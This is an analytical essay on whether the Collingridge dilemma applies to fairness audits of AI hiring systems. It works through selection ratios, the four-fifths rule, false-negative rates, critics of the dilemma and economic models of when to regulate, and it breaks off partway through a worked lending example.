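# Does the Collingridge dilemma apply to fairness auditing across the AI lifecycle?

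## The dilemma, the AI lifecycle and fairness audits

The Collingridge dilemma is the claim that people can easily control a technology only before they know what harm it does, and that once they know, control is expensive and slow. David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in England, set it out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. The dilemma is relevant to AI systems that sort people, such as those that rank job applicants or score borrowers. Lawmakers who want these systems audited for fairness have to decide whether to require audits while a developer gathers data, while it builds the model, or while an employer or bank uses the result. If Collingridge's claim holds here, early audits will find little, and by the time later audits find harm, it will be expensive to undo.

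Hiring is a good test case because AI hiring systems are common and the law on job discrimination is old. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces that law, warns that these tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

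### Two problems in one dilemma

Collingridge held that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. He argued on page 19 of the book that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. In the early stages "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling the technology, and by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling observe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation cite this passage far more often than they engage with the argument around it.

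The motor car was one of Collingridge's own examples. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) recounts that people in 1908 could still have changed the car's design and use easily, but could not foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later the damage was plain, but change had become hard. Collingridge attributed this to entrenchment, in which other technologies, routines and interests come to depend on the car, so changing it means changing them too.

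The example contains two separate claims. The knowledge problem is that people know too little early on to say what should change. The control problem is that by the time the harm is clear, change is expensive, slow or politically blocked. Croy, who recasts the argument in strict logical form, traces failure in the first case to unreliable prediction and in the second to rigidity, which are different defects supported by different evidence. A technology can have either problem without the other. If people can foresee the harm well enough, they can regulate early, even if the technology later becomes hard to change. If late repairs are inexpensive, they can wait and see. There is a dilemma only where both problems affect the same technology, so showing that one exists is not enough to establish it.

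*Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that knowledge and control are in tension because a technology's effects usually become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life, and these same processes make it hard to change. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. He called this property corrigibility, a term AI safety researchers use differently, for a system's openness to human correction. Croy doubts that anyone can price corrigibility in Collingridge's sense in advance.

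### One hiring system, three stages

*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants, warns that unfairness can enter an AI system at any point from the first choice of a problem to deployment. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes a similar view and sorts many of the mechanisms by where they arise. Three stages are enough to examine the question of timing.

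Suppose a hotel chain buys software from a specialist firm to rank applicants for front-desk jobs. The firm is the provider, the organisation that builds or supplies the system, and the chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses it on people. The applicants belong to two groups, A and B, which might be men and women or two ethnic groups.

The data stage comes before training and includes choosing the problem and the outcome to predict, then collecting and labelling the data. The chain wants to hire good receptionists but has no record of who is good at the job, so the provider uses a stand-in, which is whether a new employee's supervisor rated them "good" after a year. If supervisors have been giving group B lower ratings for the same work, a model that predicts the rating perfectly is still unfair, because the rating itself is unfair. Birhane describes this as labelling bias, in which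 outdated stereotypes go unchecked when people label and categorise data.

The model stage covers training, selection and testing, before the system affects anyone. An ordinary engineering choice at this stage can cause trouble. Suppose the chain's records hold nine employees from group A for every one from group B, and the provider is comparing two models. The first predicts the rating correctly for 86% of group A and 70% of group B, and the second for 84% and 82%. Across all the records, the first model is more accurate, by 84.4% to 83.8%, so a provider that looks only at overall accuracy will ship it. Birhane's entry describes how this can happen in general. When training weights all errors equally and one group dominates the data, the model may reduce errors for the majority by making more for the minority. Here the choice is poor even by the provider's own standard. Applicants are split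 equally between the groups, and if the accuracies carry over, the first model will be right for 78% of them and the second for 83%. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for this kind of difference between the data used to build a model and the cases it is applied to.

The deployment stage is the period in which the system's outputs affect real people, including updates and withdrawal. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and the software places 175 of group A and 155 of group B above its cut-off. Recruiters can override the software, and they select another 25 applicants from group A who fell just short, because something in their résumés looked familiar, but only 5 from group B. This brings the totals to 200 from group A and 160 from group B. Leslie and colleagues list both over-reliance on automated outputs and distrust of them among the biases of this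 stage, and a recruiter can easily over-rely on the outputs for some applicants and distrust them for others. An audit of the provider's code or data before deployment could not have found those 30 decisions, because recruiters had not yet made them.

### Who audits, and what they can see

A fairness audit is a structured check of whether a system treats or affects groups of people differently without justification. The auditor starts with a difference between groups and then has to ask what explains it. For hiring, Burrows gives a question that has applied to every screening device since 1964: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Leslie and colleagues give the example of a job advertisement for native English speakers, which disadvantages applicants of other nationalities even if they are fluent.

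What an auditor can check depends largely on who the auditor is. The developer's staff see the most of the early stages. They have the training data, the labels and the candidate models they discarded, and they can retrain and test again at will. But they usually lack the customer's records. The provider of the hotel software would know that 175 and 155 people cleared the cut-off, if the software reports back at all, but would not know about the recruiters' rescues. The developer's staff also have a commercial interest in the product they are checking.

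A contracted auditor can examine only what the contract covers. An auditor hired by the provider may see the model and a test set, while one hired by the hotel chain may see the applicant records but not the training data. The auditor needs access to both firms to trace a disparity in the final selections back to a bad label. The client pays for the audit and may decide whether anyone else reads the findings.

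Outsiders, such as journalists, academics and campaign groups, generally have neither the code nor the labels. They can submit applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, or collect results from people the system has assessed. Birhane traces today's auditing practice to such work, including a 2016 investigation by ProPublica journalists of software that predicted reoffending, and a 2018 test by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of three commercial facial recognition products for differences by gender and skin tone. Outsiders are the most independent of the three, but they can hardly begin testing before a product is on the market. Part of the knowledge problem is therefore a lack of access, since some early facts about a system can be discovered, but not by the people with the strongest reason to look for them.

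### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Auditors state their findings in fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare groups. The simplest metric for hiring is the ratio of selection rates. The hotel chain selected 200 of 1,000 applicants from group A, a rate of 20%, and 160 of 1,000 from group B, a rate of 16%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8. On the software's shortlist, before any recruiter acted on it, the ratio was 0.155 / 0.175, or about 0.89.

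American enforcement agencies have long judged such ratios by a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the EEOC (2024) text, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not if the rate is above four-fifths. The hotel chain's ratio is exactly four-fifths, a case the wording leaves open. If it had selected one fewer person from group B, the ratio would have been 0.795.

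The line is not a strict cutoff. Smaller gaps can still count as adverse impact if they are significant in both statistical and practical terms, and larger ones may not count if they rest on small numbers. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap at least as wide as that between selection rates of 20% and 16% would arise by chance only about one time in fifty if the true rates were equal, by the standard test for comparing two proportions. With 100 in each group and the same percentages, chance would produce such a gap a little under half the time. The ratio is 0.8 in both cases, but only the larger sample gives the auditor good evidence of a real difference. A regional employer with a few dozen applicants a year may therefore use a system for a long time before anyone can tell whether it is unfair, so the knowledge problem can persist well into deployment. The Guidelines reduce this problem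 by letting agencies consider results over a longer period, or results from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere.

They also focus on the end of the process. If the whole selection process shows adverse impact, the employer should examine its components; otherwise, the agencies will usually leave the components alone. On this approach, the 0.8 for the final selections is the figure that matters, and the 0.89 for the software is a clue to where the disparity arose.

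A low ratio does not settle whether the employer broke the law. An article in the National Law Review distinguishes adverse-impact analysis, a statistical method for measuring outcomes, from the legal theories that use it. The relevant doctrine is disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. The Supreme Court read this doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The employer in that case required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test, though neither was significantly related to the jobs. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a modern claim. First, the complainant shows that a particular practice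 causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the complainant can still win by proving that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The Guidelines themselves may not last. In the same June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called them "still in effect" but concluded that they are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to them from its hiring regulation. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported a plan to rescind the EEOC's interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*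 reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not change Title VII. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims under it, and auditors could still calculate the selection-rate ratio.

### A second metric, a different answer

The selection ratio doesn't reflect which applicants could do the job. A common alternative is the false-negative rate, the share of able applicants whom the process rejects. Suppose that, by the standard in the supervisors' ratings, 250 applicants in group A and 200 in group B would make good receptionists. The chain rejected 100 of these applicants from group A and 80 from group B, which is 40% of each group's able applicants. The groups fare equally by this metric, though the selection ratio is at the edge of the four-fifths rule.

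The chain also cannot simply equalise the selection rates without changing the false-negative rates. Suppose it keeps total hiring at 360 but selects 180 from each group, dropping 20 people from group A and adding 20 from group B. If half of those dropped and half of those added are able, the false-negative rate rises to 44% in group A and falls to 35% in group B. Birhane's entry lists both ideals in this example, demographic parity (equal selection rates) and equal opportunity (equal treatment of those who qualify), among the most commonly used fairness criteria, and reports no agreement on a single definition. Choosing between them is a judgement about what fairness requires, and someone still has to make it however much data is collected.

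The supervisors' ratings also deserve suspicion. Suppose they hide 50 able people in group B, all of whom the chain rejected.

| | Group A | Group B, by the supervisors' ratings | Group B, by fair ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Selected | 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Able to do the job | 250 | 200 | 250 |
| Able but rejected | 100 | 80 | 130 |
| False-negative rate | 40% | 40% | 52% |

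An auditor who trusts the ratings finds no gap in false negative rates. With fair ratings, the same auditor would find a gap of 12 percentage points in the same selections. The fault at the data stage has also corrupted the measure that would detect it. Time may not help much, because deployment produces plenty of data on selection rates but doesn't show how the applicants the hotel chain rejected would have performed, unless someone makes a special effort to find out. Collingridge expected harm to become apparent as a technology spreads, which is too optimistic for this kind of harm.

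### What it means for a duty to bind

A legal duty binds at a stage when it governs what people do, or what results they produce, at that stage. A duty on the hotel software could bind at the data stage by requiring the provider to check the supervisors' ratings for bias before training on them. It could bind at the model stage by requiring the provider to report accuracy for each group and to prefer the candidate model that performs more evenly across groups. It could also bind at deployment by making the hotel chain answerable for its final selection rates. Compliance can be checked at a different time from when the duty binds. For example, a regulator could examine the labelling years later. The Uniform Guidelines mostly bind at deployment and on the employer, who should keep records of the impact of its selection procedures by race, sex and ethnic group. In one respect they also bear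 on the model stage, because an employer that has to show its procedure is valid should also investigate alternatives with less adverse impact.

Whether the dilemma applies to fairness auditing then depends on how much of the unfairness a system will cause can be known to an auditor at each stage, and on the control cost at that stage, Collingridge's term for what it takes to apply a remedy. Researchers can measure both. The knowledge problem predicts that the knowable share is small at the data and model stages and grows in deployment, while the control problem predicts that control cost rises over the same stages. Croy's list of the factors behind control cost is a useful guide to what to count: the expense of monitoring, the damage an error does when it occurs, and the time needed to correct it.

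The faults in the hotel system show that a knowledge problem and a control problem can occur separately. The provider could catch the biased ratings early, for instance by having a second person re-rate a sample of employees without knowing their group, and new ratings would cost fairly little at that point. After deployment, the same repair means new ratings, a retrained model, fresh tests and some remedy for the people already rejected. The biased ratings therefore pose a control problem but not much of a knowledge problem. Nobody could have known of the recruiters' overrides beforehand, but a new instruction and a monthly count might be enough to stop them. A system could contain both faults and still escape the dilemma, because neither fault is both hard to foresee and hard to correct.

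A fault would fit Collingridge's description if it appeared only in use, after the chain had closed its regional hiring offices, tied staffing plans to the software's scores and let go the people who knew how to hire without it.

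## Conceptual arguments about when the dilemma holds

Collingridge did not think technologies had to become hard to change. He expected people to keep making mistakes about technology however carefully they studied it beforehand, so he advised them to aim for corrigibility rather than better forecasts. Some critics doubt that anyone can follow this advice, and others think he misdescribed how technologies develop. Their arguments can establish what would have to be true for the dilemma to apply to fairness audits, but not how often it is true.

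### Decisions that people can correct

Genus and Stirling trace Collingridge's advice to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances when researchers refute mistaken ideas. Collingridge rejected the view that a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it. He was especially critical of Bayesian methods, in which people assign a probability to each possible outcome and choose the option with the best expected result. He thought people developing a new technology decide under ignorance, because they cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone say how likely each one is.

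Corrigibility involves both the knowledge problem and the control problem, because people have to find a mistake and then undo it. An audit helps only with finding it. If the hotel chain's monthly audit finds a low selection ratio but the chain is locked into a five-year contract for the software, the decision to buy it is still hard to correct.

When nobody knows the control cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they abandon them. Suppose the provider offers the hotel chain two five-year contracts. One costs $400,000 upfront. The other costs $10,000 a month, or $600,000 over the five years, and the chain can cancel at any time. If the chain drops the software after a year, it will have spent $400,000 under the upfront contract and $120,000 under the monthly one. Collingridge would favour the monthly contract, even though it costs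 $200,000 more if the chain keeps the software for all five years.

Croy's doubt about pricing corrigibility applies here. If the chain will either leave after one year or stay for five, the monthly contract is cheaper on average only if the chance of leaving exceeds about 42%. To use that figure, the chain must roughly estimate how likely it is to find a serious fault, which is the kind of forecast Collingridge said nobody could make early on. Collingridge held that people can judge flexibility from the system alone, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. Croy replies that people build technology to achieve something at a reasonable cost, not for the sake of flexibility, and that whether flexibility helps depends on the surroundings.

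Croy thinks most technologies fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. He compares the car in 1908 with the electric car in 1990, whose effects people could forecast far better because they already had long experience with cars. When knowledge is scarce, he thinks developers should include some correctable options among those they pursue, but that not every option has to be correctable. Hiring software looks more like the electric car. Employers and courts have argued about biased selection tests for more than half a century, so a buyer can forecast some of what might go wrong.

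Collingridge also advised people to keep their options open, for instance by relying on many small units rather than a few large ones, even though this loses economies of scale. Following this advice, the hotel chain could rent software from four providers for different regions, so that it could drop one without halting recruitment. But unfairness would be harder to detect, because each system would assess only 250 of the 1,000 applicants from each group. If a system selected 20% of one group and 16% of the other, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in four, compared with one time in fifty for the full sample.

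A further remedy was to prefer technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and the mistake would "make little difference to the final pay-off". The chain could use the software only to set the order in which recruiters read applications, and have them read every one. A bad score would then delay an applicant's review rather than rule the applicant out. But a hiring system can look insensitive to error when only the employer's pay-off is counted, even if its mistakes are serious for the people it assesses. If the software wrongly rejects an able receptionist and the chain hires another able one, the rejected applicant has lost a job even though the chain has lost almost nothing.

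### What makes a technology rigid

Besides entrenchment, Collingridge identified competition as an obstacle to change. Competition can narrow the range of options when every firm tries to improve the same kind of product and none explores alternatives. Something like this may have happened with hiring audits. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, observes that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. If all vendors compete on passing the same audit, employers will struggle to find one that offers evidence of anything else.

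Collingridge's third obstacle was the dogmatism of experts. Genus and Stirling give his example of Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings established a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge blamed unequal funding for rival experts, the dominance of a few people in a field, and rules that keep important facts secret. A fairness auditor paid by the provider and bound by a confidentiality agreement faces similar pressures. Collingridge did not object to experts acting as advocates, since he expected them to disagree. On that view, the remedy is to let a second auditor, perhaps one working for applicants, examine the same records.

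The last obstacle was scale. Collingridge found that high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle had long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. A model that ranks hotel receptionists has few of these features, and its provider may be able to retrain it in days. But a provider that has built its product on another company's large general-purpose model can't retrain the underlying model itself. Even so, the rigidity in the hotel example comes mainly from contracts, staffing and lost skills, which an audit of the software alone would miss.

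Collingridge also described a self-reinforcing pattern he called the hedging circle. Energy planners who feared shortages made generous forecasts of demand and built power stations to match. Consumers then adjusted to the plentiful supply, so the forecasts came true. The same could happen in hiring. If employers install screening software because they expect a surge in applications, and then make applying easier because the software can cope, applications will surge and employers will need the software. Each employer's decision would look sensible, but the cost of going back to human screening would keep rising.

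### Objections to the early-late picture

Critics have accused Collingridge of treating technology and society as separate, with society acting on technology from outside. Genus and Stirling cite Ron Johnston, who made this charge in 1984, and Collingridge's somewhat defensive reply the next year that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Kiran (2012) continues this criticism in *Responsible design*, arguing that technology and society define each other and that projects which ignore this will work against their own aims. In a companion paper on telecare in Dutch homes, *Does responsible innovation presuppose design instrumentalism?*, he warns designers against overlooking how a technology takes on its meaning and function in practice.

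At the hotel chain, the recruiters' decisions to rescue 30 applicants were as much a part of the selection system as the scores, and a better model would not have changed what the recruiters did. Kiran's argument also makes early and late stages harder to separate, since people work out what a tool is for while developing and trying it. An auditor could learn from a pilot, when recruiters have begun to use the software but the chain has not yet reorganised around it. Collingridge's reply suggests he would have accepted this, so the criticism changes where an auditor should look without refuting either half of the dilemma.

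Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, argue that the dilemma rests on three assumptions about the order in which technologies develop, knowledge, and who has the power to intervene. They doubt all three and note that Collingridge was vague about what "early" and "late" mean. They mainly argue that much modern research serves a purpose from the start, so people can judge its purposes and potential early, even when they can't predict its consequences.

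This argument bears on the knowledge problem and suits fairness audits well. At the data stage, anyone with access can see that the hotel software will be built to reproduce supervisors' ratings, and can judge without a forecast whether those ratings are a fair standard. But that judgement does not reveal whether group B's selection rate will be 5% or 25% lower than group A's, and only the larger gap would fail the four-fifths rule. Liebert and Schmidt themselves do not believe the dilemma can be eliminated completely.

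Kudina and Verbeek (2019) argue in *Ethics from Within* that a technology can change the values by which people judge it, a difficulty that better forecasting would not remove. They studied how people gave privacy new meanings in online discussions of Google Glass, spectacles with a small computer and camera. If values change in this way, an auditor who applies today's standard may be measuring the wrong thing by the time the product is in wide use. Kudina and Verbeek recommend a modest kind of anticipation that draws on how people talk about a technology as they encounter it.

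Fairness in hiring is probably more stable than privacy was in that case, because Title VII has supplied a standard since 1964. But lawyers still dispute what the statute requires, as the Justice Department's 2026 opinion on disparate impact shows. Sollie, in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, denies that Collingridge's problem is a true dilemma, but he describes a related difficulty, which is that people are uncertain about both a technology's consequences and how to weigh competing moral considerations. Choosing between the selection ratio and the false-negative rate involves moral uncertainty.

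Collingridge wanted interest groups to share control of technology, each with a veto, so that they would have to correct mistakes together. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to decide which groups a technology affects, or how weak groups could influence strong ones. Job applicants illustrate the problem because they are not parties to the contract between provider and employer and usually don't know how the software scored them. How hard a system is to change therefore depends partly on who is trying to change it. The employer could alter its cut-off in an afternoon, while a rejected applicant might need years of litigation to force it to do so.

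Genus and Stirling take from Collingridge the idea of holding innovators accountable for qualities people can observe now, such as openness and reversibility, rather than for outcomes nobody can yet see. For hiring software, this would mean requiring a provider to keep its training data and earlier versions, and an employer to keep a way of recruiting without the software. A regulator could check both on the day of purchase without predicting any disparity.

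Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, objects that the dilemma identifies a timing problem without explaining why people lack the knowledge, and he offers an organisational explanation. In one of his examples, an insurer's pricing system converts addresses into locations, which carries the demographic make-up of each neighbourhood into the risk scores. The data engineer knows about this step but regards it as routine, while colleagues who would see a fairness problem don't know it exists. Even if the engineer noticed the problem, managers might discount an ethical warning from someone they consult only on technical matters. Gogoll concludes that neither ethics training nor a review board would be enough alone, because each addresses only one of these obstacles. His argument is theoretical, but if he is right, part of the early ignorance that Collingridge took for granted arises because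 people in the same firm don't combine what they already know.

### Familiar harms and unfamiliar harms

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, asks why societies have controlled some risks well despite the dilemma. He draws on cases from about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, comparing them separately on what people knew and what they could control. The table compares his six types of risk with discrimination by hiring software, starting with the three easier types.

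| Type of risk | Example | Does discrimination by hiring software fit? |
|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar mechanism of harm | Pollutants from combustion | Mostly |
| Precaution built into equipment and routines | Civil aviation | No |
| Risk from scientific research itself | Early experiments on recombinant DNA | No |
| Newly discovered mechanism of harm | Damage to the ozone layer by CFCs | Rarely |
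| Harm that depends on social responses | Drivers travelling further in more efficient cars | Yes |
| Loosely defined technology | Nanotechnology, artificial intelligence | Only if the law targets "AI" in general |

The most encouraging entry is that the mechanism of harm is familiar. Parson argues that a new industrial process may be poorly understood even though chemists have known for decades how its emissions behave. He expects newly identified mechanisms of harm to predict trouble better than new technologies do. By this test, discrimination should be fairly manageable. A new kind of model that learns from biased ratings will tend to reproduce the bias, as older models did, and the hiring practices in *Griggs* were discriminatory without involving any software.

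The comparison with pollution is weaker for quantities. An engineer can estimate a power station's sulphur emissions from the fuel it burns, but nobody can work out a gap in selection rates from the bias in the ratings alone. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. At a cut-off that half of group A clears, about 42% of group B clears it too, a ratio of 0.84. At a cut-off that 20% of group A clears, the ratio falls to 0.74, and at 5% it is 0.65. The same scores could therefore pass the four-fifths rule at one employer and fail it at another with a higher cut-off. The provider could calculate all three ratios before selling the software, but it wouldn't know which cut-off a customer would choose or what the recruiters would do afterwards.

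Parson's socially driven risks are hard to manage because they depend on how people use a technology. His standard example is the rebound effect, in which drivers respond to better fuel economy by driving more and lose up to a third of the saving. Regulators find such risks harder to predict and control, because they have to reach many scattered users as well as one manufacturer. The recruiters' overrides are a small example of a socially driven risk.

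Hiring also lacks the conditions that made aviation safe despite limited knowledge. Parson attributes aviation's safety to a small number of competent operators, standard designs, layers of backup and a lack of political opposition to strict safety rules. Thousands of employers use hiring software, many without technical staff, and American politicians disagree about whether disparate impact should be unlawful.

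Parson's optimism about pollution also depends on nature being able to recover in the meantime, because governments usually let a harmful activity spread before controlling it. People rejected by an unfair system may not recover the careers they missed. For the harder risks, Parson proposes that assessors speculate in a disciplined way about how people might want to use a new capability, and that regulators act sooner with rules they can later tighten or relax. He acknowledges that this would shift some power from elected bodies to technical ones.

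### A technology, a system or a release

Collingridge wrote about whole technologies, such as the car and nuclear power. A fairness auditor usually examines one system, and may examine only its latest release, the version the provider most recently sent to customers. A new release of the hotel software could come out in the software's fifth year, several decades after the first computerised hiring tools, so an audit at that point would be early for the release but late for the technology. This matters for the knowledge problem because people can learn from earlier releases and similar systems. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge himself thought knowledge about a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes with a technology that nobody has yet used.

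The dilemma applies most strongly to automated hiring as a whole. If most of the hotels in a city use the same hiring software, an applicant it underrates may find no work at any of them, and an audit of a single chain would not detect this. Narayanan describes another such effect, which arises because employers use automated assessments mainly for low-paid work such as retail and call centres, and seldom for the psychologists and software engineers who build them. The burden therefore falls on poorer people, but fairness metrics do not capture it because they usually cover one decision system at a time. Such effects emerge only as the technology spreads, and by then vendors, job boards and personnel departments all have an interest in keeping it.

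Whether the dilemma holds for one system depends on the fault, as the biased ratings and the recruiters' overrides showed. For one release, the dilemma is often weak. Suppose the hotel chain receives 250 applications a week from each group, and a new release cuts group B's selection rate from 16% to 12%, or ten fewer hires a week. If the chain compares the first week with the week before, chance alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in five. If it compares the first four weeks with the previous four, chance would do so about one time in a hundred. A chain that checks monthly can therefore return to the old release after group B has lost about 40 jobs, while one that audits once a year might not act until group B has lost 520.

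Going back to an earlier release is easy only if the provider has kept it and it still works with the customer's other software. It also doesn't fix a fault that every release shares, such as training on biased ratings. Easy repairs to individual releases may even worsen the problem for the system as a whole, because an employer whose supplier fixes each fault quickly has little reason to maintain another way of hiring. A law requiring audits of new releases could therefore work well while the technology as a whole became harder to change.

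### Earlier applications to AI ethics

Several authors have applied the dilemma to AI. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) quote Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that before deployment, developers struggle to identify the harm their systems will do, and that problems emerging later can be "difficult or impossible to trace back to their source". Burr and Leslie say this challenge is sometimes called Collingridge's dilemma.

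The match with Collingridge's dilemma is only partial. The difficulty before deployment is his knowledge problem. Difficulty in tracing a fault is also a lack of knowledge, but it arises later, when Collingridge expected knowledge to be plentiful. Tracing a fault is also a separate problem from controlling the system. An employer may be able to switch the software off even if it can't explain a disparity. Another may trace the disparity to a single column of data but be unable to change anything because it has dismissed its recruiters. Raji and colleagues have therefore identified an additional obstacle, ignorance late in the lifecycle, which makes repair harder even when a system has not become entrenched.

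Burr and Leslie also criticise auditing itself, writing that methods such as audits "show up on the scene a moment too late" because these methods examine a system from outside after others have made the important choices. They propose that developers should support each ethical claim they make about a system with a structured argument and evidence, starting before they collect data. They also propose that developers leave time to return to earlier steps when problems appear, which is close to what Collingridge meant by corrigibility. Burr and Leslie accept that some harms will remain unforeseeable, so their method would reduce the knowledge problem without removing it.

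Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) use the dilemma to argue for early regulation in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. They say that policing, credit-scoring and welfare systems become hard to change once institutions build them into their infrastructure. They present the European Union's AI Act as a way to act early while staying flexible, for example through regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a system under official supervision before they sell it.

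Their historical evidence fits the argument less well than they suggest. They report that an airline passenger in the United States or Canada in 1959 faced a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, and that the risk in the United States and the EU has since fallen to about 1 in 29 million. They credit regulation, including an American law of 1958 and safety guidelines from the 1980s. But commercial flying was already decades old by 1958, so this is a case of regulators successfully controlling an established technology. It supports regulation while counting against the control problem. The same is true of SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, because a court ruled against it in 2020, when it was already in use. (Eguiluz and colleagues link that ruling to the Dutch government's resignation, which in fact followed a separate scandal over child benefits.)

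### Whether fairness metrics measure the harm

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and co-author of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, has a more basic objection to fairness audits. He thinks the statistical properties of an algorithm have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". In his view, fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, including the officials who use the algorithm and their institution, so asking whether the algorithm is fair is a category error.

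His best evidence comes from Kentucky, where judges began using a risk score to help decide whom to release before trial. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. The researcher Megan Stevenson found that this was because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, not because the score was more racially biased than the judges. Within any one county, the two groups benefited about equally.

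A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants and raises its release rate by 10 percentage points for both groups, while an urban county has 500 of each and raises its rate by 2 points for both. Across the two counties, 100 more of the 1,400 white defendants are released (about 7 points), compared with 20 more of the 600 Black defendants (about 3 points). An audit of the score before deployment would not have found this disparity, because it came from how judges in different places responded to the score.

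Narayanan's objection therefore strengthens the case for a knowledge problem in audits at the model stage. It has less force against an audit at deployment that uses actual decisions. The selection ratio in the Uniform Guidelines, for example, is already a property of the whole process. Narayanan and his textbook co-authors also accept metrics as diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination, but object to using them as targets that a system must meet.

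He also names a few cases in which organisations responded to a biased algorithm, such as when Amazon scrapped a tool for screening résumés and a British police force changed a tool for assessing suspects. He says none of these organisations would have acted without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal pressure. These cases suggest that late correction is possible when the fault lies in the algorithm and outsiders can apply enough pressure. He believes such cases are a small minority, because in most cases the harm comes from a failing institution, the lack of a right to appeal, or a political disagreement about how much inequality a company should have to remedy.

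No change in timing can answer the part of his argument about tools that do not work. Journalists in Germany found that one video-interview product gave the same applicant a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Narayanan has called such products elaborate random number generators and thinks they demean the people who have to perform for them. A tool that scored applicants at random would tend to select both groups at the same rate and so pass the four-fifths rule, whether it was audited early or late. Without a disparity to support a disparate-impact claim, the employer might never have to show that the tool is related to the job.

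## Formal models of when to set rules and when to check them

Economists have built mathematical models in which a regulator chooses when to intervene in AI. They invent the payoffs, so the models can't show how often the Collingridge dilemma arises. The models can show which assumptions lead to which advice, and economists who start from different assumptions have given opposite advice.

### A lender, a regulator and an uncertain economy

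*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) describes a game between a firm and a regulator who want different things. The firm uses training data, which signal the conditions it will meet, to choose a model. Those conditions become clear only when it deploys the model. The regulator can set rules for three points in this sequence. Before training, it can restrict how the firm uses data, for example by barring a variable. Between training and deployment, it can examine the finished model and decide whether the firm may use it. After deployment, it can look at the results and punish the firm for bad ones.

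Their worked example concerns credit risk, not discrimination. A lender chooses between a risky model that lends to many people, a conservative model that lends only to very safe borrowers, and an imprecise model that adds pointless noise. The economy then turns out to be stable or unstable.

| Model | Lender's profit: stable / unstable | Regulator's utility: stable / unstable | Visible outcome: stable / unstable |
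|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 / 2 | 5 / −1 | Great / bad |
| Conservative | 4 / 1 | 2 / 2 | Good / good |
| Imprecise | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Bad / bad |

The lender earns most from the risky model whether the economy is stable or unstable. The regulator also prefers that model in a stable economy, because more people get credit, but prefers the conservative model in an unstable economy, because marginal borrowers can't repay.

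The training data are encouraging with probability 3/4 and discouraging with probability 1/4. If they are encouraging, the economy turns out stable with probability 2/3 and unstable with probability 1/3. If they are discouraging, the economy is certain to be unstable. Overall, the economy is equally likely to be stable or unstable.

With no rules, the lender always chooses the risky model, and the regulator's expected utility is ½ × 5 + ½ × (−1) = 2. A rule that stops the lender from using the signal in the training data changes nothing, because the lender would choose the risky model anyway.

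Suppose the regulator instead imposes a harsh penalty that cuts the lender's profit to −6 whenever the outcome is bad. Even with encouraging data, the lender now expects only ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × (−6) = 2 from the risky model, against ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 1 = 3 from the conservative one, so it always chooses the conservative model. The regulator's utility is 2 again, because the penalty prevents the good extra loans as well as the bad ones.

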